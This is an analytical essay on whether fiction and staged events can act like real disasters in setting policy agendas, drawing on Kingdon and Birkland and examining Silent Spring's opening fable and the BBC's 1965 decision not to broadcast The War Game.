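# Fiction and staged catastrophe as substitutes for real disasters

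## Focusing events and what a fictional one would need to do

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and which pushes a problem up the political agenda. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a government can neglect a danger for years and then legislate against it soon after an oil spill or a terrorist attack. A surrogate focusing event is a fictional or staged harm that has some of the political effects of a real one. Candidates include novels and films about nuclear war, climate change or plague, exercises in which officials talk through an invented emergency, and, in recent years, scenarios and demonstrations of what artificial intelligence might do. Surrogates are of most interest where learning from the real event would mean suffering terrible harm.

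Two American cases from the 1980s show the difference between a disaster that happened and one that people only saw on a screen. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, the spill broke a long legislative deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City. The real city was unharmed, so any change in policy would have to come from what viewers had imagined.

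### The policy window

The standard account of how events reach the agenda comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon rejected the idea that a government notices a problem, then asks its officials for solutions, then picks the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his alternative as three streams that run side by side, each at its own pace.

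The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, only a fraction of which they take seriously. A worsening statistic or bad news about an existing program can draw their attention to one, but Kingdon thought that problems often need a push, and later scholars have studied disasters more than any other kind of push. The policy stream holds proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts suggest ideas, revise them and suggest them again, often for years. Kingdon compared this process to natural selection in a passage reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to specialists and the public. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of power in Congress, pressure from interest groups and what politicians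 take to be the national mood.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Most windows close unused. Attention shifts much faster than people can draft proposals, so a proposal generally has to exist before its problem becomes urgent. Kingdon described advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", and he used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who join a proposal to a problem at the right moment.

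A film can add to the problem stream, and perhaps shift the national mood a little, but it cannot supply a costed bill or a majority in Congress. If Kingdon is right, the same film should have far more political effect in a year when a campaign has a proposal ready than in a year when nobody has one, and ranking films by how frightening they are would miss most of what determines their effect. Real crises are constrained in the same way. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that even a major event may not hold attention for long unless it reinforces a worry that people already had.

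### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, made the idea narrower and easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He wrote of "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

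A focusing event is sudden. The Alaskan spill became a national problem within days, and companies that wanted to keep oil transport off the agenda had no time to prepare. A focusing event is also relatively rare, which is partly why a plane crash gets attention that the steady toll of road deaths does not. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, so near misses count, such as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which by all accounts killed no one. The harm affects, or could affect, a definable place or community, such as the stretch of Alaskan coast hit by the oil. Policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time as the public, so they cannot agree on an account before people start asking for one.

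Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the definition. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not meet it, because experts had expected a pandemic, the disease took weeks to spread and the harm had no single location. The abstract of *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event. The strict version is more useful for judging fiction because it gives a list of features to check a story against.

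Birkland's most useful finding is about how interest groups lobby after a disaster. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he recalls from his earlier research that environmental groups appeared before congressional committees much more often after the Exxon Valdez spill than before it, and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil-industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did appear, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the Exxon Valdez. The environmental groups were trying to widen the conflict, while the industry was trying to contain it. This pattern varies with the type of event and with how the groups in a field are organized, according to *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). The Exxon Valdez spill was so useful to environmental groups because organizations already existed that knew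 how to use it.

### Fiction against the definition

A television film fits part of this definition well. Millions of people, including officials, can see it at the same time, and its pictures can be more vivid than news footage. But it is less sudden than it seems, because the network announces the date in advance and anyone who expects to lose from the broadcast can prepare a reply. Birkland notes that policy scholars usually reserve the term "focusing event" for events that the main players cannot plan to their own advantage, which excludes protest rallies, for example. A commercial network's film is a mixed case because no campaign planned it, but campaigns can plan their own activities around the broadcast.

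The broadcast does no harm, so it lacks the consequences of a real disaster. It leaves no dead or injured, so no survivors testify, and no member of Congress has to answer to a damaged district. There is no liable party to sue or summon, as there was in Exxon. No inquiry spends a year collecting evidence and then publishes recommendations that put the disaster back in the news long after the first coverage has faded. There is also no proof that a safeguard failed.

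That missing proof is probably the most serious gap. After a disaster, reformers can say that their proposal would have reduced or prevented the harm. After a film, defenders of existing policy can answer that the safeguard failed because the plot required it. Defenders sometimes play down real accidents too. The nuclear industry said that Three Mile Island's backup systems had worked, but it had to make that case despite a damaged reactor.

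Fiction does have advantages over real disasters, whose causes are often unclear. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, as Birkland recounts, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and thin school budgets, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 raised a much wider range of aviation-security issues than the hijackers' simple methods would suggest. A fiction writer can choose the disaster that best illustrates the danger and show how each cause leads to its effect. The drawback of this control is that the audience knows the writer chose the events.

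Kingdon's looser definition also includes symbols that catch on, so a work of fiction could qualify. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. But he thought that such symbols reinforce something already under way and seldom start it. Birkland would drop symbols from the definition, though he also argues that large disasters become symbols, to which each side attaches the meaning that suits it. If so, a real disaster should become more like a famous film over time, as fewer people have any direct connection with it.

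Staged events raise a further difficulty, which the historian Daniel Boorstin named in *The Image* (1961). A pseudo-event is planned, planted or incited mainly so that the press will report it. *The continuing rise of contrivance* (Taylor, 2008) quotes his description of a typical one: "not a train wreck or an earthquake, but an interview". In Boorstin's example, a hotel that wants more prestige forms a committee to hold an anniversary banquet, and reporters come to photograph it. *What is a pseudo-event?* explains that the banquet then serves as evidence that the hotel matters to its community. The organizers can also make the occasion as dramatic as they like and write the press release beforehand.

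A disaster exercise with cameras in the room fits this description fairly well, and so does a prepared showing of a misbehaving AI system. A novel fits it badly, because a novelist mostly wants readers. A staged demonstration can still expose a real weakness, just as the hotel may have been a good one. But critics can ask whether any of it would have happened had nobody arranged it, a question that doesn't arise when a ship runs onto a reef by accident.

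### Five measures

When people claim that a film "woke up the public", they may mean several quite different things. Five measures keep them apart:

- Attention is how many people saw or heard of the thing, and how much the press and legislators talked about it. DeLeo and colleagues, for instance, measured attention to epidemics by counting *New York Times* stories and entries in the *Congressional Record*.
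- Concern is how worried people say they are, how likely they think the harm is and how high they rank it among other problems.
- Action is what people then do, such as donating, joining a group, writing to a representative, marching or changing their own habits.
- Policy is what governments do, from hearings and budgets to laws, treaties and decisions by a head of government.
- Duration is how long any of these effects lasts.

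Attention and concern both relate to an issue's salience, meaning how much people think and talk about it, which is separate from the side they take. Two people can be equally shaken by the same film about nuclear war, but one may want disarmament and the other a stronger deterrent.

Success on one measure does not carry over to the next, because each depends on different people and faces different obstacles. Millions may watch for entertainment. Viewers who were already worried have little room to become more so, and newly worried viewers may see nothing useful to do. Campaigners can fill a park and still face a legislature with a majority that opposes them, which in Kingdon's terms is a problem without a favorable politics stream. A film can also affect policy without shifting public opinion, if an official sees it privately and changes a decision. Birkland looked for the effects of disasters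 over two years and cautioned that some appear quickly and fade just as quickly. A poll in the week after a broadcast covers about one hundredth of that two-year period.

Many real disasters do badly on these measures too. DeLeo and colleagues report that many fail to set off the mobilization that usually accompanies a change in the agenda. They also find that single events tend not to open policy windows, which come more often from accumulated experience. School shootings draw intense attention but seldom change policy. After Columbine, Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could legislate on, while most of the explanations people offered for the shooting led to no law.

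Even when a law follows a disaster, it may have little to do with what the disaster revealed. The political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before September 11, and the commission that investigated the attacks began work only after the act had passed. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* adds the case of FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Although the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, and attention to natural hazards fell.

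The fair comparison for a film is a typical real disaster, which brings a burst of coverage and often no major change in law. Political scientists study the Exxon Valdez spill and September 11 because so much followed from them, so comparing a film with those events sets the standard too high. The films people remember are also a skewed sample, because people recall the handful that seem to have mattered and forget the rest.

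### How researchers measure an effect

The simplest way to measure a film's effect on the public is to ask people the same questions before and after the broadcast. With a good sample, the results represent the whole country, but they also include the effects of anything else that happened in between. If an international crisis breaks out in the same week, researchers can't separate its effect from the film's.

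Another method is to compare people who watched with people who did not. This can mislead badly because of self-selection, since viewers choose whether to watch. Suppose that 400 people in a town of 1,000 already worry about some danger when a film about it comes on television. The film is watched by 60 percent of the worried and 20 percent of the unworried, and it changes nobody's mind.

| Invented town | Worried | Not worried | Total | Share worried |
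|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 240 | 120 | 360 | 67% |
| Did not watch | 160 | 480 | 640 | 25% |
| Everyone | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |

A pollster who calls the day after the film finds that worry is 42 percentage points more common among viewers than non-viewers. The figure is accurate, but the film had no effect. Polling the same people beforehand would have shown that 67 percent of the eventual viewers were already worried.

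The comparison can also understate a film's effect. People who missed the film still read about it and talk to neighbors who saw it, so a film that changes viewers' opinions may change non-viewers' opinions too, which shrinks the gap between the groups. Both designs are quasi-experiments, meaning before-and-after or group comparisons without random assignment.

Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to see either the film or something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same questions. In the invented town, two random halves would each contain about 200 worried people, so any gap larger than sampling noise could be attributed to the film. But the setting is artificial. Volunteers watch on request, without a national argument going on around them, and they often answer minutes later, when they can probably guess what the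 researchers hope to find. The method also can't be used for most older cases, such as the 1983 broadcast, because researchers can't randomly assign viewers after the fact.

Experiments also can't show much about policy, where the sample may be one president or one vote. Researchers instead rely on diaries, minutes and dates, above all to check whether the change was already under way before the film appeared.

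To measure how long an effect lasts, researchers have to question the same people again weeks or months later. Suppose that 40 percent of a randomly chosen audience is worried before a film, 55 percent on the night and 42 percent six weeks later, while a comparison group stays at 40 percent throughout. Researchers who stopped on the night would report a gain of 15 points, although only 2 points remained six weeks later. Some participants also drop out before the follow-up, and if the bored ones leave first, the effect will look more durable than it was.

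## Silent Spring and the environmental movement

The American marine biologist Rachel Carson opened *Silent Spring* (1962), her long, documented case against pesticides, with a fictional disaster. Popular histories often credit the book with starting the environmental movement. If they are right, its opening chapter may be the most successful surrogate focusing event on record. No one surveyed the same readers before and after they read the book, so the evidence for this claim is limited to dates, laws and polls taken for other purposes.

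### The invented town

The chapter, "A Fable for Tomorrow", is under three pages long. Carson describes a farming town with trout streams and so many migrating birds that people travel a long way to watch them. Then a blight arrives, and chickens, cattle and sheep sicken and die. Doctors see illnesses they can't explain, and children collapse at play and die within hours. The birds vanish, hens sit on eggs that never hatch, and the apple trees flower without bees, so there will be no fruit. The only clue is a white granular powder that fell like snow some weeks earlier and still lies in the gutters. Carson writes that the people, not an enemy, "had done it themselves."

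Carson then steps out of the story to say that the town does not exist and that she knows of no community that has suffered everything on her list. "Yet every one of these disasters has actually happened somewhere", she adds, and many real places have already suffered several. The *New Yorker*, which ran the first of three long excerpts from *Silent Spring* (1962) on 16 June 1962, printed a slightly bolder version, in which she warns that the town might soon have "thousands of real counterparts". In the book, she says only that it might easily have a thousand.

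The real harms included dead robins on one campus, dead fish in another state and a sick farm worker somewhere else. They were too gradual and scattered to be a focusing event. In her opening chapter, Carson gave them a single place and time by setting them all in one town and one spring. She also raised the question of what had caused them, and she used field studies, spraying records and laboratory work to answer it in the other sixteen chapters. Readers who suspected that she had picked her disasters for effect could look them up in the list of main sources at the back of the book, which is arranged by chapter and page.

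The fable is frightening because all the harms strike one town together. The sources can show that each harm occurred, but not how likely they were to occur together. Anyone who remembered only the first three pages came away with an exaggerated picture of the danger.

The powder also drew on an existing fear. Linda Lear, an environmental historian, points out in her introduction to the 2002 edition of *Silent Spring* that Carson used the public's knowledge of nuclear fallout as a reference point. In the second chapter, Carson traces strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, from rain into soil, then into grass and grain, and finally into human bones. She then describes pesticides passing from one organism to another in much the same way. By 1962, Americans had been reading about strontium-90 in milk for several years, so they already had some idea of how an invisible poison could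 reach their food.

### From the serial to the DDT decision

Expecting a fight, Carson asked her publisher to have lawyers check the manuscript line by line, insisted on libel insurance and had her contract cap her liability, according to the notes to *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer*, a July 1962 *New York Times* article. Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, threatened the publisher with a libel suit. The trade association for farm chemicals spent $25,000 on advertisements, pamphlets and letters to editors, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*. Lear puts the industry's spending at $250,000. The figures may be compatible, since the first covers only one association.

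Monsanto answered the fable with one of its own. "The Desolate Year" describes an America that goes without pesticides for a year and falls to insects, hunger and disease. The company distributed 5,000 copies in October 1962, a few weeks after the book came out. (The Environment & Society Portal dates the parody to 1963.) Monsanto copied Carson's disclaimer, claiming that all the major events had occurred, though not in the same year. Both fables therefore used the same reasoning, so readers could choose between them only by looking at the evidence behind each.

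Pesticide makers attacked Carson by name, which gave reporters a quarrel to cover. The oil companies that Birkland studied, by contrast, avoided mentioning the Exxon Valdez after the spill. Perhaps a made-up town looked easier to refute than a wrecked tanker. Some of the book's critics had not read it. In a speech that autumn, Carson quoted a Pennsylvania newspaper's report on two county farm offices, where nobody the reporter spoke to had read the book "but all disapproved of it heartily".

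The dispute reached television on 3 April 1963, when *CBS Reports* broadcast an hour on *Silent Spring* to an audience usually estimated at 10 to 15 million. Three of the five sponsors had withdrawn. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, told viewers that if people followed Carson, "we would return to the Dark Ages". He also claimed that the Audubon Society's Christmas bird count showed robins increasing by nearly 1,200 percent in two decades. Farm newsletters widely repeated the figure, and scientists refuted the argument after it appeared in a journal in 1964.

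On 15 May 1963, six weeks after the broadcast, President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee published its report on pesticides. Kennedy had started the review the previous summer, after a reporter asked him about the subject and he mentioned Carson's book. The committee recommended working toward an end to the use of persistent toxic pesticides, which stay in soil and body fat for years. It also wrote that people had generally been unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until *Silent Spring* appeared. This is unusually direct evidence of the book's influence, from scientists who had no reason to flatter Carson.

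*How 'Silent Spring' Ignited the Environmental Movement* (Griswold, 2012) recounts that Carson was dying of breast cancer when she testified before a Senate subcommittee on 4 June, and that she kept the illness almost entirely secret. In May 1964, a month after her death, Congress closed a loophole that had let companies keep selling a pesticide "under protest" after the Agriculture Department refused to register it. This narrow reform can be traced to the book in a few steps.

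A much longer chain of events connects Silent Spring to the DDT decision. In 1966 Victor Yannacone, a Long Island lawyer, sued the county commission that sprayed DDT on marshes to kill mosquitoes. Several local scientists helped him, including Charles Wurster, who had documented bird deaths in New Hampshire after towns sprayed their elms. The suit won a temporary halt to the spraying, and in October 1967 Yannacone and the scientists founded the Environmental Defense Fund to bring more cases. The fund fought DDT in Michigan and Wisconsin, then petitioned the federal government. On 14 June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the new Environmental Protection Agency, banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the United States, overruling the official who had presided over months of hearings.

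By then the scientific case against DDT had changed. In 1967 and 1968, after Carson's death, biologists had shown that the eggshells of hawks, falcons and other birds of prey had thinned since DDT came into use, and this finding became one of the strongest arguments against the chemical.

### The origin story and its critics

*Women Who Invented the Sixties* credits Rachel Carson with "creating the modern environmental movement" in 1962. Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*, notes that history books date the movement's birth to the day the first *New Yorker* excerpt of *Silent Spring* appeared. An early review in the *New York Times*, quoted by Stoll, compared the book to fiction, calling it a 20th-century *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, after the 1852 novel that turned many Northern readers against slavery.

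The case for a large effect begins with the book's sales, which reached hundreds of thousands of copies. Presidential advisers and senators responded within a year, which is fast for Washington. Lear adds that communities whose homes and fields had been sprayed from the air against their wishes began to organize. Carson did not want to abolish insecticides, and her last chapter describes biological methods of controlling insects, which gave frightened readers something specific to demand from officials. Clapp argues in *Social Identity as Grammar and Rhetoric of Motives* that Carson also offered readers an identity as citizens resisting contamination, which the environmental justice movement later took up.

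In *Big Books and Social Movements*, the sociologists Meyer and Rohlinger (2012) treat the idea that a book launched a movement as a myth. They examine four books of the 1960s that supposedly did so: *Silent Spring*, Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* on women's lives, Michael Harrington's *The Other America* on poverty and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* on car safety. They argue that the popular story of each book shortens the time the movement took to develop and leaves out the governments and organizations that got it going. The story survives because it is simple and resembles a personal conversion, in which someone reads a book and sees the world differently. It can also suit a movement's leaders, who may prefer a story about an inspiring author to a messier history.

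By her own account in the acknowledgments of *Silent Spring*, Carson joined an argument that other people had started. She says she realized she must write the book after Olga Owens Huckins, who had seen "a small world made lifeless", wrote to her in January 1958. She thanks scientists at many government agencies, and the people who spoke out first against the poisoning and were "even now fighting the thousands of small battles".

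One of those battles took place on Long Island, where federal and state planes sprayed DDT in fuel oil in 1957 to kill gypsy moths. A group of residents led by the ornithologist Robert Cushman Murphy sued and lost, and in 1960 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Carson drew on the trial for her book. Nine years after the first suit, people in the same area sued over DDT again and got the spraying stopped for a time. The two suits are about the closest this history comes to a comparison of before and after the book. Carson's defenders can point to the different result, though her critics can reply that Long Islanders were suing over DDT five years before the book came out, and that the second group had better science and a more aggressive lawyer.

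The historian Montrie, in *The Myth of Silent Spring*, traces the movement further back, to the industrial age and to labor unions, sportsmen's clubs, racial and ethnic organizations and community groups. He objects to a "songbirds and suburbs" history that leaves these groups out. The farm workers' union led by Cesar Chavez fits his argument. In 1970 it won contracts with California grape growers that barred DDT from their fields, two years before Ruckelshaus acted.

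These critics' argument allows for the book having had some effect. The Society Pages, summarizing the sociologists' argument, grants that books have a role but says it is more often symbolic, a matter of how people remember a movement afterward. That seems too strong for *Silent Spring*, given what Kennedy's advisers wrote in 1963, but it is more plausible for Earth Day. Meyer himself, commenting online on Dreier's *How Rachel Carson and Michael Harrington Changed the World* (2012), called Carson and the others massively interesting but said that people attribute too much to the texts and that there are more effective things to do than writing.

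Carson's opponents also rely on the origin story. Since the 1990s, and especially around the centennial of her birth in 2007, libertarian and conservative writers have accused her of causing millions of malaria deaths by getting DDT banned. That charge depends on *Silent Spring* having had enormous power over policy. But the American ban did not cover exports, and according to the Environment & Society Portal, the World Health Organization stopped using DDT against malaria because overuse in farming had bred resistant mosquitoes.

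### The real events

*Silent Spring* appeared during a series of real alarms. On 9 November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary announced that some cranberries from the Pacific Northwest carried traces of a weedkiller that caused thyroid tumors in rats. Shops pulled the fruit and sales collapsed. The scare had most of the features Birkland looks for in a focusing event, including an identifiable culprit and a single date on which the news reached the public. But it was over within a season. Growers received compensation, the next harvest sold, and no national movement against farm chemicals formed.

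Thalidomide is a sharper comparison because it made American news in the same summer as the serial. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere had prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. Congress then revived and strengthened Senator Estes Kefauver's stalled drug bill, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the *Post* story. This closely fits Kingdon's account, in which a ready proposal meets a sudden problem. Reformers had no comparable pesticide bill waiting, and DDT remained legal for another ten years.

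The thalidomide scandal also helped Carson. When her book reached the shops in September, Americans had just seen photographs of children harmed by a drug that its makers had called safe, and Carson drew the parallel herself in interviews. Her warning about under-tested chemicals would surely have met more doubt a year earlier, so the scandal probably accounts for some of the effect that people credit to her prose.

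*Silent Spring* may also have affected how people saw later disasters, by making them readier to notice an accident and to see it as part of a pattern. In November 1963 millions of fish died in the lower Mississippi. The following spring federal investigators blamed the insecticide endrin and traced much of it to a Memphis plant owned by Velsicol, which had threatened to sue over the book. Fish kills had happened before, but this one came after the press and a Senate subcommittee had spent a year discussing pesticides.

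Two accidents in 1969 show how timing affected the public response to disasters. On 28 January a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and spread some three million gallons of crude along a wealthy and well-photographed coast. On 22 June, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. The river had burned about a dozen times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage. Firefighters put this one out within half an hour, and Cleveland's newspapers gave it little space. It became a national symbol after *Time* ran an article on polluted rivers that August, illustrated with a photograph of the 1952 fire. The article and photograph had this effect largely because by 1969 a national audience already cared about dirty rivers.

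Earth Day is more closely connected to the Santa Barbara oil spill than to Carson. Gaylord Nelson, a senator from Wisconsin, visited the site of the spill in August 1969. On the same trip he read about campus teach-ins against the Vietnam War and decided to organize one on the environment. An estimated 20 million Americans took part on 22 April 1970. In September 1963, a year after *Silent Spring* came out, Nelson had persuaded Kennedy to make a conservation tour of several states, but by his own account the tour failed to put the subject on the national agenda.

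### Eight years

The available numbers cover the 1960s unevenly.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans choosing air and water pollution as one of three problems the government should tackle (Gallup) | 17% (1965) | 53% (1970) |
| Sierra Club members | about 15,000 (1960) | more than 100,000 (1970) |
| DDT used in the United States | about 80 million pounds (1959) | about 12 million pounds (early 1970s) |
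| All pesticides used in the United States | 196 million pounds (1960) | 631 million pounds (1981) |

Concern tripled in Gallup's figures, but the increase came in the second half of the decade. The figures also start three years after the book, so they don't cover any rise in concern it caused in 1962. Even in 1965, soon after the CBS program and the Senate hearings, only a minority considered pollution a priority. Much of the Sierra Club's growth came from its 1966 campaign against dams in the Grand Canyon, which had nothing to do with pesticides. The communication researcher G. Ray Funkhouser counted 109 articles on the environment and pollution in three newsmagazines from 1960 to 1970, against 861 on the Vietnam War.

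Of the rows in the table, DDT use fits the origin story least well. It peaked in 1959, three years before the serial, and fell as insects became resistant and farmers switched to newer products, while total pesticide use kept rising. The figures in the last row come from the history magazine *Origins*, which reports American use of about a billion pounds in 2017. One reason, according to the magazine, is that after *Silent Spring* regulators stopped debating whether pesticides in general were safe and judged them one at a time, so they could ban DDT while approving its replacements. Carson had asked for a change in the whole approach to insects.

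The gap between the first excerpt and Earth Day was seven years and ten months. Within Birkland's two-year span, *Silent Spring* led to heavy attention, a presidential report, hearings and a modest law, about as much as a fairly influential real disaster would. If the book had been enough to start a mass movement, some sign of one should have appeared by 1964 or 1965, when its fame was fresh. Instead the surge came at the end of the decade, after the Santa Barbara oil spill and after the civil rights and antiwar movements had taught a generation how to organize. The book may still have worked slowly, by recruiting the scientists, lawyers and readers who were ready when the spill happened. The history of the Environmental Defense Fund gives this explanation some support, but it fits DDT much better than dirty rivers or wilderness.

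It is hard to say how much of *Silent Spring*'s influence came from its opening fable. The fable is about one percent of the text, and Rachel Carson was already famous for *The Sea Around Us*, a bestseller about the oceans. The best evidence that the opening mattered is that Monsanto parodied it and not the other sixteen chapters.

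## The War Game and Threads in Britain

In 1965 the BBC made *The War Game*, a film about a nuclear attack on England, and then refused to broadcast it. Carson's opponents were responding to a book already on sale, but senior British officials saw the film before the public could and wrote down what they expected it to do. Their memos are good evidence of what they feared, but the fears were guesses. The ban therefore does not prove the film's power, though admirers often treat it as proof. The film's later history and the BBC's 1984 broadcast of *Threads*, a second nuclear drama, provide a rough check on the officials' fears.

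### News from an imaginary war

Peter Watkins was 29 when he made *The War Game*. His previous film, *Culloden* (1964), had covered the Jacobite defeat of 1746 as if a television crew were on the battlefield interviewing soldiers, and he used the same method to depict a nuclear attack on Britain. He recruited more than 350 people in Kent, nearly all of them amateurs, and filmed them with a hand-held camera. When he asked the Home Office how many hospital beds would be available after an attack, someone in government asked the BBC why he wanted to know, according to Television Heaven's *The War Game*.

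The War Game lasts 47 minutes. A calm narrator explains how a crisis over Vietnam and Berlin turns into a nuclear exchange. A warhead meant for an airfield overshoots and explodes six miles from Canterbury, and a firestorm destroys Rochester. Each surviving doctor has at least 350 casualties, so police shoot the people who are beyond help. Hungry crowds seize a food warehouse, and firing squads execute some of the rioters. On Christmas Day someone asks orphans in a Dover refugee center what they want to be when they grow up, and they either stay silent or say they don't want to be anything.

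Watkins cut between these scenes and interviews that looked like ordinary television. Passers-by reveal how little they know about nuclear war. An actor playing an Anglican bishop defends "the war of the just", in lines that Watkins adapted from real statements, and the film then cuts to a family burning to death in their car. The narrator links many of the invented details to real events. For example, officials collect wedding rings from the dead to help identify them, as the authorities in Dresden did after the 1945 bombing.

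Carson had defended her invented town the same way, on the grounds that each of its disasters had already happened somewhere. Watkins's defense had a similar weakness. He could cite Dresden and Hiroshima to support his account of the aftermath, but he had no precedent for how a nuclear war would begin, and officials aimed much of their criticism at that part of the film.

### The decision not to broadcast

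Much of what historians know about the government's part comes from Cabinet Office files, which *Who banned The War Game?* (Cook, 2017) puts in date order. The most important figures were two men at the top of the BBC, Hugh Greene, the director-general, and Lord Normanbrook, the chairman of the governors. Greene had a reputation as a liberal, but he had also run broadcasts to the Soviet bloc and psychological warfare against communist guerrillas in Malaya. Normanbrook had been the government's chief planner for nuclear war as cabinet secretary. Both had wanted to shelve the film at the script stage, but Huw Wheldon, a senior programme executive, persuaded them to let Watkins make it, on condition that they would see it before deciding whether to show it.

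On 6 September 1965 Normanbrook told Burke Trend, his successor as cabinet secretary, that the government ought to look at the film. Two days later, over lunch with Herbert Bowden, a senior minister, Greene offered to announce that the BBC had made the decision itself if the film was not to be shown. The official who recorded the conversation wrote that both BBC men "undoubtedly" assumed that this would be the outcome.

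Trend and officials from the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Post Office watched the film at BBC Television Centre on 24 September, with a brigadier representing the military chiefs. Three days later Trend sent the others a draft. He asked whether they agreed that, compared with other violent films on television, this was not a "horror" film that they could oppose on grounds of decency. If so, they could object only that it was misleading or politically inexpedient.

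He thought the film misleading because it left out the diplomacy that would precede a war and underrated civil defence. The historian Matthew Grant, whom Cook quotes, concluded that a real attack on that scale would have been worse than the film showed. Trend also feared that the film would cause "unnecessary and undesirable alarm and despondency" and a new public argument about Britain's nuclear weapons and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wanted Britain to give them up. But he warned that a case based on inexpediency would be hard and embarrassing to sustain.

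He had another worry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the film would help CND. The government was reviewing civil defence and wanted to cut it, and Cook points out that frightened viewers might have demanded more money for shelters and rescue services. Viewers could plausibly have supported CND or demanded more civil defence, but in late 1965 ministers were about to decide on civil defence, whereas nobody in power was proposing to give up the bomb. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was open for civil defence, so the film's most likely effect on policy was probably one that Watkins would not have wanted.

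Harold Wilson, the prime minister, saw the political danger in an open ban. On 12 October he decided that the government would offer no view on whether the BBC should broadcast the film, and suggested following it with a discussion among suitable people. On 5 November Trend and two other officials criticised the film to Normanbrook and told him that ministers had not seen it. Normanbrook said that he personally opposed showing it. He then wrote to Greene that Whitehall, meaning the senior civil service, would be "relieved" if the BBC decided against it.

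On 26 November the BBC announced that the film was too horrifying for broadcasting, and that it had decided this without any outside pressure. Watkins had already resigned, and one of Trend's staff had noted that this should make the film easier to suppress.

### Who banned it?

In 1980 Michael Tracey, Greene's biographer, named Normanbrook as the main force behind the ban, and Greene replied that the decision had been his alone. James Chapman, in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)* (2006), argued that the BBC had commissioned the film with reservations, had never guaranteed a broadcast and had largely made the decision itself. Mike Wayne, another film scholar, accused Chapman of making excuses for a broadcaster that was too close to the state. Shaw's *The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture* (2006) treats the ban as part of the longer relationship between the BBC and the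 state. Tony Benn, the minister responsible for broadcasting in 1965, considered the ban a clear case of government censorship, according to the BBC's *The War Game*.

Cook thinks many people were involved in the censorship of the film. In his Conversation article *The War Game*, written for general readers, he calls the censorship "entirely consensual" at the top of the BBC. That fits the documents better than the view that ministers ordered it or that the BBC made an independent editorial judgment. Greene and Normanbrook had doubts before officials saw anything, and Wilson declined to ban the film. But the BBC consulted the government, learned what its officials would prefer and then denied any outside pressure. Ministers were also considering making the BBC carry advertising, which gave its leaders a reason to accommodate the government.

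Historians have found no BBC record from the three weeks after the 5 November meeting that shows who made the final decision about the film, or why. The public reason may have been partly sincere, because Greene later said that the film had horrified him more than it had Normanbrook. Trend's remark about horror films shows only what the civil servants thought. But Greene had offered to take responsibility for a ban more than two weeks before the civil servants saw the film, so horror is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

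### A banned film in circulation

The film was still shown despite the ban. It opened at the National Film Theatre in London on 13 April 1966, won a prize at Venice and, a year later, won the Academy Award for best documentary feature, although the war it depicted was fictional. The British Film Institute handled cinema bookings and private screenings. CND campaigned with the film, and in the early 1980s it and other groups were still renting it for public halls and schools. The BBC broadcast it on 31 July 1985, in a season marking forty years since Hiroshima. Ludovic Kennedy, who introduced the broadcast, estimated that as many as six million people had already seen the film, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*.

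The critic Kim Newman, in *The War Game Review*, argues that the ban made *The War Game* more accessible, because the BBC showed most programmes of the period only once before they disappeared. The ban also let campaigners say that the authorities were hiding the truth. At a CND screening, someone could introduce the film, answer questions and sign people up afterward, which a broadcaster would not have done.

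But people who go to a CND meeting mostly agree with CND already. Six million viewers over 19 years is also fewer than *Threads* reached in a single evening, and a broadcast in 1965, when most British homes could receive only two channels, might have drawn many more. It would also have reached people who had not planned to watch a film about nuclear war, and people across the country would have argued about it in the same week. Because of the ban, the film seems to have received much less immediate attention but stayed in use among activists for longer.

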